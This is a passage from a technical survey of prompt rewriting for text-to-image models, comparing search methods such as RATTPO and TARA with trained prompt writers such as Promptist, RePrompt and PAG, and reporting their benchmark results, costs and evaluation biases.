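3. The program averages the three scores and adds the prompt and its average to the history.
4. The second language model receives up to 20 prompts drawn at random from the history, with their scores. It has to guess how to raise the score and describe this in one line, which Kim and colleagues call a hint. Drawing at random gives it bad examples as well as good ones.
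5. In the next round, the first model receives the request, the eight best prompts so far with their scores, and the hint. It then writes eight new rewrites.
6. After 20 rounds, the program returns the best of the 160 prompts.

The full search takes about ten minutes per request on one workstation GPU. The same open model, Gemma 3 27B, fills both roles. Its instructions mention only visual quality and a score, regardless of what the scorer measures.

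Here is a real case from the paper, with DSG as the score.

| Stage | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Request | two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls | 0.40 |
| In the history | Two baseballs, three tennis balls – arranged left to right. | 0.67 |
| In the history | a close-up version with "high detail, realistic materials" | 0.33 |
| After the hint | Two baseballs positioned left, followed by three tennis balls. | 0.87 |
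| After the hint | Baseball x2, tennis balls x3, left to right. | 0.67 |

The hint was "Keep the prompt concise, focusing on quantity and left-to-right arrangement", with a warning against "overly descriptive or artistic terms". The second model had inferred from the scores alone that decorative wording lowered them.

With ImageReward as the score, the hints give the opposite advice. For the request "Anthropomorphic mushroom", which scored −0.38, the hint recommended a joyful or benevolent character in clothes of glowing moss, in a sunlit magical forest, in the style of the illustrator Artgerm or Studio Ghibli. A prompt written with this hint scored 0.74, though the user had asked for none of these details. RATTPO tells the model to preserve the meaning of the request, but no step checks that it did, so only the score can guard against changes in meaning.

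Kim and colleagues compared RATTPO with the best of 160 paraphrases on several scores. The comparisons on Promptist's reward and ImageReward use requests from Lexica, a website of image prompts. The last row uses an object detector that checks whether objects are to the left of, to the right of, above or below each other.

| Score | Plain request | Best of 160 paraphrases | RATTPO, 160 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
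| Promptist's reward | −0.325 | 0.372 | 0.683 |
| ImageReward | 0.049 | 0.880 | 1.132 |
| DSG | 0.625 | 0.791 | 0.842 |
| Positions of objects | 0.133 | 0.316 | 0.416 |

Paraphrasing alone achieved between 65% and 77% of RATTPO's gain, but RATTPO was more efficient. On ImageReward, it matched the best of 160 paraphrases with about 54 prompts. On DSG, RATTPO and OPT2I were level early in the search, but then OPT2I stopped improving and RATTPO overtook it.

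All these figures use the same scorer and noise samples as the search, so they include the luck of selection described above. They show that RATTPO is good at raising a given score, but not whether people would prefer the images.

When Kim and colleagues removed the hints, Promptist's reward fell from 0.683 to 0.565. Replacing the hint with additional examples from the history gave 0.522, so the benefit doesn't come just from showing the first model more data. Hints from a search on a different score gave 0.579, barely better than none, which suggests that a hint describes a particular scorer. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the score with hints had a standard deviation of 0.090 over three runs, not much smaller than the benefit. For object positions, the difference (0.416 against 0.395) was well within the variation between runs.

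RATTPO achieved much of the gain even with a small language model. With the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in both roles, it scored 0.558 on Promptist's reward, compared with 0.372 for paraphrasing with the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Finding what is missing and rewriting for it

A history of scores shows which prompts did well, but the language model still has to infer why. A checklist of facts shows more directly what to change. For example, if the requested unicycle is missing from the image, the next prompt should describe the unicycle. A system that uses such a checklist may need only one rewrite.

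*VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates an image from the user's request, then checks it with DSG's questions, one for each concept in the request. If every answer is yes, it leaves the concepts as they are. Otherwise a language model adds detail to the missing concepts and writes a new prompt, and another step appends style words. For example, "An old man riding a unicycle" becomes a man balancing on a unicycle "with a single upright wheel", followed by "high quality, 4k, outdoors, elegant".

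The added detail can change what the user asked for. VisualPrompter's instruction for this step includes the sentence "You can create content that is not present in the given prompt." In one of its worked examples, the prompt describes a red motorcycle parked by doors with chipped paint, and the rewrite adds a white wall and specifies two doors. In a failure case, the prompt was "corgi puppy, enamel pin", which most likely means a pin in the shape of a puppy, but the rewrite described a puppy with a metal pin attached.

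Generating a second image can also help, even with the same prompt. Wu and colleagues measured this effect by regenerating the faulty images without changing their prompts. The table gives semantic accuracy for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on DSG's test requests.

| Method | Semantic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain request, one image | 72.1% |
| Rewriting by a language model, without looking at the image | 67.8% |
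| Faulty images redrawn from the same request | 73.8% |
| Rewriting by a language model, using the list of missing concepts | 73.0% |
| VisualPrompter | 77.0% |

Rewriting the request without feedback made the images less accurate than leaving it alone, because the language model added irrelevant details. Redrawing alone can produce 1.7 points of VisualPrompter's 4.9-point gain, so about a third of the gain doesn't come from better wording. Redrawing raises the score because the program keeps images that passed every question and redraws only the others.

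VisualPrompter uses the same vision-language model to find the missing concepts and to measure the result, which could inflate its scores. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with Llama 3.2 Vision, a model from another developer. The average gain on DSG across four generators was 4.6 points with Llama and 3.8 with the original model, so the choice of evaluation model doesn't explain the improvement here.

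### TARA, with a different repair for each failure

VisualPrompter responds to every failure by adding detail. That may help when an object is missing, but it won't fix a wrong count, such as two cats where the prompt asked for three. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced TARA (Type-Aware Repair Allocation), which sorts failures into eight types and has a separate instruction for each. If the relation between two objects is wrong, TARA describes a simple layout that places both. If a colour is wrong, it puts the adjective directly before its noun and repeats it.

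As an example of how TARA's rules apply, suppose the request is "three cats on a shop counter under a sign that reads OPEN" and the first image shows four cats and a sign reading "OPNE".

| Fact | First image | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| There are cats | correct | |
| There are three cats | wrong | wrong count |
| There is a counter | correct | |
| The cats are on the counter | correct | |
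| There is a sign | correct | |
| The sign reads OPEN | wrong | missing or illegible text |
| The cats are under the sign | correct | |

The semantic accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. TARA's instruction for the count is to give the number as both a word and a digit and to describe the cats as separate and fully visible. Its instruction for the lettering is to quote the exact word and ask for large, legible letters.

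A language model then writes three drafts. One expands the whole request without using the types, one applies the typed instructions, and one keeps the request almost unchanged and appends the shortest possible corrections. If the first image had scored at least 72%, the unchanged request would have been a fourth draft, since an almost correct image may only need new noise. Another call to the language model merges the drafts into one prompt, such as:

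*Exactly three cats (3), separate and fully visible, on a shop counter under a sign with the word "OPEN" in large, legible letters.*

The generator renders this prompt once, and the same judge checks the same seven facts. TARA keeps the new image only if it scores higher than the first one. Liu and colleagues call this step the repair gate.

| Repaired image | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three cats, sign correct | 7/7 | keep |
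| Three cats, sign still misspelt | 6/7 | keep |
| Three cats, sign correct, but now beside the cats | 6/7 | keep |
| Three cats, sign correct, but no counter | 5/7 | return the first image |

The last two rows show that the gate keeps the total from falling, but will accept an image that loses one correct fact and gains two others. In the last row, both repairs worked, but TARA still discards the image because losing the counter removes two correct facts (the counter itself and the cats' position on it).

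TARA has another rule for missing objects. If the counter is missing, DSG's dependency rule automatically fails the question about the cats' position on it. A rewritten prompt that only restored the counter might put it in the wrong place, so TARA adds the position to the list of repairs.

### How much TARA's repairs help

Liu and colleagues tested TARA on requests from the DSG and TIFA collections, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, Flux-dev and Janus-Pro. They ran 200 requests with each of three random seeds. TARA's semantic accuracy averaged 76.4% on DSG and 85.4% on TIFA, which was 5.6 and 2.6 points higher than VisualPrompter's. The lead was smaller on Flux-dev, at 3.3 and 1.6 points, so it may be smaller still on current generators, which make fewer mistakes to repair. Older trained rewriters mostly did worse than plain requests, both in this test and in Wu and colleagues' own.

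TARA also requires little extra computation. It renders at most two images per request and averaged 1.64, the same as VisualPrompter. It took 16.0 seconds per request, compared with 20.0 for VisualPrompter and 13.7 for rendering the plain request once.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the same judge computes semantic accuracy and decides whether TARA keeps a repaired image. Whenever the judge wrongly rates a repaired image as better, TARA keeps the image and TARA's reported accuracy rises. VisualPrompter has no such gate, so it doesn't get this advantage. To check for this bias, Liu and colleagues had four other vision-language models score the finished images.

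| Judge | Lead on DSG | Lead on TIFA | Overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, also used in the gate | 5.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma4-31B | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

TARA stays ahead under all four new judges, but its overall lead shrinks by between a fifth and two fifths, most likely because the gate partly selects for the original judge's errors. Three of the new judges belong to the same Qwen family as the original and may share some of those errors. Gemma, the only one from a different family, gives a lead of 2.4 points, which I'd treat as the best single estimate of the four.

 

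The gate matters a good deal to the result. Liu and colleagues removed parts of TARA one at a time and measured the drop in semantic accuracy on DSG:

| Part removed | Drop |
|---|---|
| Typed instructions | 3.8 points |
| Repair gate (always keep the new image) | 3.6 points |
| Several drafts (write one rewrite directly) | 2.2 points |
| Extra repairs for relations and actions | 1.3 points |

The original judge appears to have measured these drops too, so they probably overstate the value of the gate. Liu and colleagues did not give VisualPrompter the same gate, which would have been a fairer test of the typed instructions. The complete system scores 82.8% in this experiment but 76.4% in the main one. The paper describes the same generators and number of requests for both and does not explain the difference.

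Another set of figures is hard to reconcile with the headline gains. Compared with plain requests, TARA raised accuracy by 8.1 points on DSG and 9.2 on TIFA. It attempted a repair on about 64% of requests, so the attempts must have added more than 13 points on average. But the paper reports that the gate accepted only 22.5% to 29.7% of repairs, depending on the type of failure, and that accepted repairs gained 5 to 13 points, which comes to less than four points per attempt. The paper counts a repair once for every failure in the request, which gives more weight to requests with many failures, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

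People also compared TARA's images with those from the original requests, on 100 sampled cases. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, they judged TARA's image more faithful to the request in 62% of cases and the original in 18%. With Flux-dev, the figures were 58% and 20%. This is good evidence that the repairs make images more faithful, but little evidence on whether TARA beats VisualPrompter, whose images were not compared. The sample also seems to contain too many requests that TARA changed, because about a third of requests need no repair and would produce identical images, yet only about a fifth of the comparisons were ties.

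Missing objects were the easiest failures to fix, and errors in lettering were the hardest. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the generators, which often can't draw many objects, unusual poses or long text, no matter how clear the prompt is.

### When search is the better choice

Some requests need knowledge the generator lacks, such as the face of a new celebrity. For these, *World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find reference pictures on the web and pass them to the generator with the prompt. On 100 requests about memes, recent news and similar subjects, this raised a model-graded accuracy score from 75.5 to 86.8. The method requires a generator that accepts pictures as input.

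When the generator can produce what is requested, search suits a developer with few requests. Kim and colleagues report that training a prompt writer takes four processor-days, enough time for roughly 580 full RATTPO searches. A studio making 50 posters would therefore do better to search. A public service with thousands of users would soon exceed 580 searches, and its users would wait ten minutes for each request. TARA changes this calculation because it adds only a few seconds to a request.

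Search also works well when the score changes often, for example because each client has a different idea of a good image. The developer can replace the scorer and immediately run a new search, whereas a trained prompt writer may need retraining. Each search needs new hints, because borrowed hints barely helped.

Search also works with closed generators. Some services don't let users fix the noise, which makes comparisons between prompts less exact, though Mañas and colleagues saw no substantial difference when they didn't fix it. Price may matter more. If a service charged five cents per image, a full RATTPO search of 480 images would cost $24 per request, while TARA would cost at most ten cents. It therefore makes sense to try a single repair first and save the long search for requests that still fail and are worth the money.

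## Training the prompt writer

Training stores what works in the prompt writer's weights, so its first attempt at a new request should already be good, whereas a search starts from nothing each time. The model usually learns first to imitate existing prompts, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it according to the scores of the images its prompts produce.

### Imitating human prompts

Imitation needs pairs, each with a plain request and a good prompt for it. Websites hold plenty of good prompts but not the plain requests behind them, so Hao and colleagues worked backwards. For Promptist, they collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica and made four requests from each, which gave 360,000 pairs. One of the prompts was "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". (Dieselpunk is a retro-futuristic style, and pixiv is a site for sharing art.)

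| How they made the request | Request |
|---|---|
| Remove the style words | dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail |
| Remove or shuffle some of the style words | dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, dramatic |
| Have a language model rephrase the subject | a full sentence about a blue wolf that seems to belong "in a dieselpunk setting" |
| Have a language model rephrase the whole prompt | two sentences that describe the wolf and guess that it comes from a fantasy artwork |

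The target is the same human prompt in all four cases. The variety helps because users don't all write in clipped phrases. When Hao and colleagues trained only on requests with the style words removed, the model did worse on the other kinds of request too.

Promptist's language model is GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$L=-\log \pi_\theta(p \mid p_0)$$

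where $\pi_\theta(p \mid p_0)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the human prompt $p$ after reading the request $p_0$. Lowering $L$ makes the human prompt more probable. This stage took only three hours on four processors because it involves no images. For the same reason, it treats all 90,000 prompts as equally good, whatever their images looked like. Hao and colleagues stopped slightly before the model fitted the data as closely as it could, so that it would still produce varied prompts for the next stage to explore.

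### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The second stage needs requests but no example prompts. Hao and colleagues used 600,000 requests from DiffusionDB, 600,000 captions from COCO (a collection of captioned photographs) and 40,000 object names. The model writes a prompt for each request, and Promptist's reward is based on the attractiveness and relevance of the resulting images.

The training rule is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It uses a second network, also made from GPT-2, to predict what reward to expect. The difference between the actual reward and this prediction is called the advantage:

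$$A = R - V$$

If the second network predicts $V=0.3$ and the prompt receives a reward of $R=0.5$, the advantage is +0.2, and the update makes that prompt more likely. If the reward is 0.1, the update makes the prompt less likely. Without the prediction, training would reinforce almost any wording for an easy request, because the images score well regardless. PPO also limits how far one update can change the probabilities, so a few lucky images can't change the model too much. Promptist adds a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model.

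The table shows how much each stage raised the reward above that of the plain request.

| Requests | Imitation only | Imitation, then PPO | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica, style words removed | 0.36 | 0.47 | 31% |
| Lexica, whole prompt rephrased | 0.11 | 0.25 | 127% |
| DiffusionDB | 0.29 | 0.36 | 24% |
| COCO captions | 0.28 | 0.48 | 71% |

PPO improved scores most on the prompts where imitation had helped least. The COCO result is less impressive than it looks, because the PPO stage trained on hundreds of thousands of COCO captions and so had an advantage on new ones. The captions that Hao and colleagues call "out-of-domain" were out of domain only for the imitation stage. All the figures also measure the same reward that PPO was trained to increase.

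Three annotators compared the images for attractiveness. They generally preferred Promptist's images to those made from plain requests and, by a smaller margin, to those made from human-engineered prompts.

### Comparing prompts in groups

PPO requires training a second language model to predict rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids this by comparing the rewards of several prompts written for the same request. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to write prompts for the generator FLUX.1-dev.

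The model writes four prompts for each request, and the generator renders one image for each. The advantage of prompt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the four rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Take the request "a photo of a couch below a vase", with invented scores:

| Prompt | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on a shelf above a couch | 0.90 | +0.30 | +1.60 |
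| A vase on a high table behind a couch | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A couch and a vase in a bright living room | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.53 |
| An elegant vase in soft light, with a couch | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.07 |

The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.187. The update makes the first prompt more likely and the last two less likely. The second prompt is exactly average, so it has no direct effect.

To limit the size of the change, GRPO borrows a rule from PPO. Let $\rho_i$ be the new probability of prompt $i$ divided by its old probability. Training raises

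$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\right)$$

minus a small KL penalty. "Clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once the shelf prompt is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely earns nothing further in that update. Similarly, there is no benefit in pushing the worst prompt below 0.8 times its old probability.

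Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies trivial differences, as with Ban and colleagues' rescaled scores. Scores of 0.63, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58 would give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table. With only one image per prompt, these differences will sometimes be due to chance, and the model will still learn from them.

RePrompt's reward gives equal weight to ImageReward and to grades from GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model. It adds fixed bonuses for correct formatting and for a length between 15 and 77 tokens. The model writes out its reasoning before each prompt. For the couch and vase, the reasoning included the idea of putting the vase on a shelf, and the prompt then described a floating wooden shelf above the couch.

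The table gives the GenEval scores with FLUX.1-dev. The last column covers only requests about the positions of objects.

| Prompt writer | Overall | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised training only | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO only | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, both stages (RePrompt) | 0.76 | 0.62 |
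| GPT-5, untrained | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The written reasoning seems to matter. A model trained with GRPO but without reasoning scored 0.68, no better than the untrained model. Wu, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that reasoning makes the reward less variable, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only the variation among prompts that follow the same reasoning. In training, the model writes new reasoning for every prompt, which adds variation that the proof leaves out.

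RePrompt's training requests follow GenEval's sentence templates with different objects, so the model could have learned only the format of the test. To check this, the researchers retrained it on simulated user requests based on 100,000 real photographs, and it still scored 0.75 on GenEval.

GenEval can measure the benefit of rewriting inaccurately, so the human test is more informative. Fifteen people rated 30 examples from 1 to 5. Unlike Promptist's annotators, they rated how well each image matched the request. With FLUX.1-dev, the average match rating was 3.72 for plain requests, 3.95 for rewrites by the untrained model and 4.48 for RePrompt. Image quality rose only from 4.45 to 4.55. The sample is small, but the improvement in faithfulness is large and is consistent with the benchmark results.

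The reasoning can also become too elaborate. For "A photo of a bus above a boat", RePrompt wrote about a bus that shimmers like a mirage over a luxury yacht, with passengers who carry on as if nothing had happened. The overall score fell from 0.76 to 0.73 when the limit on reasoning rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens.

### Learning from preferred and rejected prompts

GRPO needs a score for each image, and a judge's scores can be unreliable. Picking the better of two images may be easier for a judge, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such choices. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO instead of GRPO for this reason. Despite the paper's title, its method trains a prompt writer.

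For each request, the language model writes five prompts and the generator renders one image from each. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares every pair of images in both orders to cancel out any tendency to favour the first image, making 20 comparisons for each criterion. An image gains a point for each win and loses a point for each loss. The prompt whose image has the highest total becomes the preferred prompt $p_w$, the one whose image has the lowest becomes the rejected prompt $p_l$, and the other three are not used further.

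DPO then lowers the loss

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_w\mid p_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_w\mid p_0)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_l\mid p_0)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_l\mid p_0)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round, and $\beta$ is 0.1. $\Delta$ measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred prompt and away from the rejected one. It starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. If the preferred prompt becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, $\Delta$ is 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63. The formula contains no scores, so a pair of prompts with nearly equal scores counts as much as a pair with a large gap.

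Chen and colleagues repeated the process for six rounds of 10,000 requests, with the latest model writing new prompts each time. They trained a general writer using criteria for image quality, overall match with the request, and physical details such as counts and positions. For a second version, the aesthetics writer, they added attractiveness as a fourth criterion. Six rounds require about 3.6 million comparisons even for the general writer, which helps explain why they used 64 H100 processors.

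The test of both versions used 500 real user requests. GPT-4o compared images from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, with images from DALL-E 3. The table shows how often FLUX.1-schnell won.

| Prompt writer | Image quality | Attractiveness | Match with request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 46.9% | 31.4% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained, with examples | 47.5% | 30.7% | 42.2% |
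| General writer | 49.4% | 47.6% | 56.1% |
| Aesthetics writer | 49.5% | 81.8% | 42.4% |

Adding attractiveness to the criteria removed almost all of the improvement in faithfulness, even though two of the other three criteria measured faithfulness. One user asked for "a low light photo of a city at night". The prompt writer trained with the attractiveness criterion moved the scene to dusk and added "a kaleidoscope of twinkling lights", and the picture came out too bright. In another case, it left out the user's instruction that the man should be fat.

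The general writer also adds details that weren't in the request, and its prompts grew longer with each round. By the fifth round, it had added ancient carvings, torches and a starry sky to "An stylized entrance to a rocky cave". After the sixth round, quality and attractiveness began to fall while the match with the request kept improving, so Chen and colleagues stopped training there. They evaluated the results with GPT-4o and standard benchmarks instead of human raters.

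On GenEval with FLUX.1-dev, the general writer scored 0.79 and RePrompt scored 0.76. But the plain requests also scored higher in Chen and colleagues' test, at 0.70 compared with 0.66 in RePrompt's, so both methods raised the score by about the same amount. RePrompt's model is less than a twentieth of the size of the general writer.

Model size made little difference in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Averaged over the three columns above, the win rate was 49.9% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 51.0% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The model family made a bigger difference. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters reached only 40.9%, hardly better than no rewriting.

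The two papers differ on whether to begin with imitation. Chen and colleagues skipped this supervised first stage because, in early trials, it made the model explore less and fit its training prompts too closely. In RePrompt, it raised the final score from 0.72 to 0.76. The stage is now optional because a modern language model, unlike GPT-2, can already rewrite prompts when asked. A developer can test both versions, and skipping the stage saves the work of collecting example prompts.

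### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever scores best. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Promptist gives very different requests similar endings. Their method, PAG (Prompt Adaptation with GFlowNets), aims to write each prompt with a probability that depends on its reward, so that several good prompts stay in use. The target is

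$$\pi^{*}(p\mid p_0)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid p_0)\;e^{R/\tau}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the imitation model and $\tau$ is 0.05. Suppose the imitation model finds two prompts equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. The target makes the better one $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The worse one still appears in roughly one case out of eight.

In theory, PPO with a KL penalty has a target of the same form, with the penalty strength in place of $\tau$. Promptist's penalty strength is 0.2, which would make the better prompt only 1.6 times as likely. This target wouldn't produce nearly identical prompts, so Promptist's lack of variety must come largely from how training approaches it.

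GFlowNets (generative flow networks) pursue it differently. The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through branching pipes. Each unfinished prompt has a flow $F$, which a separate network estimates, and the choice of the next token divides this flow among the possible continuations. For every step from an unfinished prompt $s$ to a longer one $s'$, training tries to satisfy

$$F(s)\,\pi_\theta(s'\mid s)=F(s')$$

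The flow into a finished prompt must equal the right-hand side of the target formula. If all these equations hold, the model writes each prompt with exactly the target probability.

In practice, a plain GFlowNet lost its variety as well. As training went on, more and more units in the network became almost inactive. PAG therefore makes three changes:

- It resets the last layer of the flow network every 2,000 steps.
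- It draws about half of its training examples from a store of earlier prompts, favouring those with high rewards.
- It gives feedback on unfinished prompts, based on how likely the imitation model finds them.

On COCO captions, the full method scored 0.88. It scored 0.70 without the resets, 0.56 without the feedback on unfinished prompts, and 0.30 without the preference for high-reward examples.

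PAG uses the same language model, reward and starting point as Promptist, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator, so their training rules are easy to compare. Each method wrote 16 prompts per request. The variety score is the average distance between the embeddings of those 16 prompts, which represent their meanings as numbers.

| Training | DiffusionDB, reward | DiffusionDB, variety | COCO, reward | COCO, variety |
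|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| PPO (Promptist) | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| PAG | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The rewards in this table are for the best of the 16 prompts. That favours a method with varied prompts, because varied attempts are more likely to include an excellent one. This measure suits a product that generates many candidates and shows the best, but it doesn't establish whether a single prompt from PAG beats a single prompt from Promptist.

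On COCO, PAG's prompts were more than four times as varied as Promptist's, but the variety of the images rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. A user who wants several different pictures to choose from may notice little change. The comparison uses only automatic scores, so it doesn't measure which images people would prefer.

### Letting the writer grade its own images

The methods above take their rewards from other models, but in self-rewarding training one vision-language model both writes the prompts and grades the images. *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses VILA-1.5-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, for both tasks.

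The model first learned to rewrite prompts and grade images by imitation, using about 104,000 rewriting pairs and 52,000 grading examples made with a larger model from the same family. It then wrote eight prompts for each request, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 rendered them. The same model graded each image three times for attractiveness, likely human preference and relevance. The prompts with the highest and lowest totals formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model also rated its own written assessments, and a second set of pairs trained it to grade better.

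| Stage | Aesthetic score | PickScore | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.50 | 20.74 | 0.27 |
| After imitation | 5.95 | 20.79 | 0.25 |
| After first DPO round | 6.31 | 20.81 | 0.24 |
| After second DPO round | 6.59 | 20.86 | 0.24 |

As with Promptist, the images were more attractive but matched the request less closely by CLIP's measure. Twenty volunteers preferred the final version to the imitation version in about 55% of comparisons. They chose the image they found more appealing, so the test doesn't show whether the images still matched the request.

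There is little sign that the model became a better judge as it became a better writer, which is the hope behind self-rewarding training. On pairs of images with known human choices, its accuracy was 66.1% after imitation and 66.4% after the first DPO round. A version with a fixed judge ended with lower scores, at 6.26 for aesthetics and 20.73 for PickScore, but it is hard to attribute the difference to better judgement when accuracy barely changed.

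Using one model as both prompt writer and judge is risky because both roles then share the same mistakes. If the model can't count teacups in a picture, it will give full marks to a picture with the wrong number, and training will reinforce the prompt that produced it. If the judge also changes during training, its standards can drift towards whatever the writer already produces. The writer's output and grades would then appear to keep improving, and nothing in the training loop would reveal the error.

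*PRISM* (Tang, Luo et al., 2026) reduces the risk of drift by using a frozen copy of the prompt writer as the judge. The prompt writer is Qwen3-VL-8B and the generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training uses GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which computes advantages within a group of eight prompts, as GRPO does, but limits probability changes for the whole prompt instead of for each token.

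PRISM's judge gives separate grades for match with the request, attractiveness and likely human preference, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Instead of adding them up, the reward measures how far the image falls short of perfect grades. One part looks at the overall distance from perfection and the other only at the largest weighted shortfall. Here is the calculation for two imaginary images:

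| Grades (match, attractiveness, preference) | Weighted sum | Overall-distance part | Largest-shortfall part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.725, 0.725, 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

A weighted sum gives the two images the same score. PRISM's reward mixes the last two columns, so it scores the balanced image clearly higher than the beautiful one that gets half the request wrong. In Tang and colleagues' test, replacing a weighted sum with this mixture raised the TIFA score from 88.1 to 91.4 and left the aesthetic score almost unchanged. The mixture is a practical way to reduce the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found.

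After training, PRISM can rewrite a request directly or use a first image to correct what went wrong. With the first image, its TIFA score was 91.4, compared with 76.1 for plain requests. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 87.5 in the same role, so most of this gain didn't require training. CLIP similarity also rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.299, unlike in Yang and colleagues' results.

Tang and colleagues also trained a version with an external judge, and that version scored 90.0 on TIFA. Self-grading therefore did no visible harm, at least as measured by scorers not used in training. Those scorers may miss some of the same errors as the model, and only human raters could rule that out.

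### Revising the prompt during generation

PromptLoop, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, changes the prompt while the generator is removing noise from the image, whereas the methods above keep it fixed. A vision-language model receives the half-formed image and rewrites the prompt for the remaining steps. Reinforcement learning trains this model to make revisions that improve the final score.

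PromptLoop can correct the prompt before the image is finished, so a failed attempt may not require generating a second image. But diffusion models usually set the layout in the early steps and the fine detail later, so adding a missing cow to the prompt near the end is probably too late. PromptLoop also has to run the language model several times per image, and it needs access to the generator's intermediate states, which paid online services don't normally provide.

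### Training compared with search

The cost of training varies widely:

| System | Language model | Processors and time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist (PPO stage) | 117 million parameters | 32 V100s for 2.5 days | 80 |
| PAG | GPT-2, as in Promptist | 4 A100s for about 24 hours | 4 |
| RePrompt | 3 billion parameters | 8 A100s for about 6 hours | 2 |

The A100 is a faster processor than the V100, so the true gap is smaller than the one in the last column. RePrompt took little compute to train mainly because its reinforcement learning used only 1,000 requests. With four images per request and three passes through the data, training required about 12,000 images, whereas Promptist needed millions.

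Once trained, the writer is far faster than RATTPO's ten-minute search. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured 30 seconds per image with RePrompt, including 20 seconds for FLUX.1-dev itself. Two earlier methods that refine the result over several attempts took 110 and 140 seconds and scored lower on GenEval.

The case for training is weaker against single-repair methods such as VisualPrompter and TARA, which are also quick, so a trained writer has to produce better images to justify its training. PRISM did, scoring 91.4 on TIFA, compared with 87.8 for VisualPrompter and 85.1 for OPT2I, which searches for longer. The newer training methods therefore seem to improve on the older rewriters that did badly in Liu and colleagues' test.

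However, GPT-4o scored 90.3 in the same test without special training, by looking at the first image and rewriting the prompt. GPT-5 came within 0.03 of RePrompt on GenEval. Before training a model, a developer should measure how well a current general model does with good instructions. Training a small model makes most sense when it has to run cheaply at high volume, or when the developer can't send users' requests to another company.

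A prompt writer doesn't always need retraining for a new generator. Chen and colleagues trained a writer on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used it with FLUX.1-schnell, where it scored 0.79 on GenEval, compared with 0.75 for a writer trained on FLUX.1-schnell. But rewriting prompts lowered Janus-Pro's GenEval score from 0.79 to 0.68, even with a writer trained for that generator. Chen and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro is overfitted to GenEval's original wording, because rewriting helped it on other benchmarks.

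Yun and colleagues' results show that the training rule affects transfer too. They trained the writers with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the prompts on other generators, using Promptist's reward and the best of 16 prompts:

| New generator | Imitation only | Promptist | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| SSD-1B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
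| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

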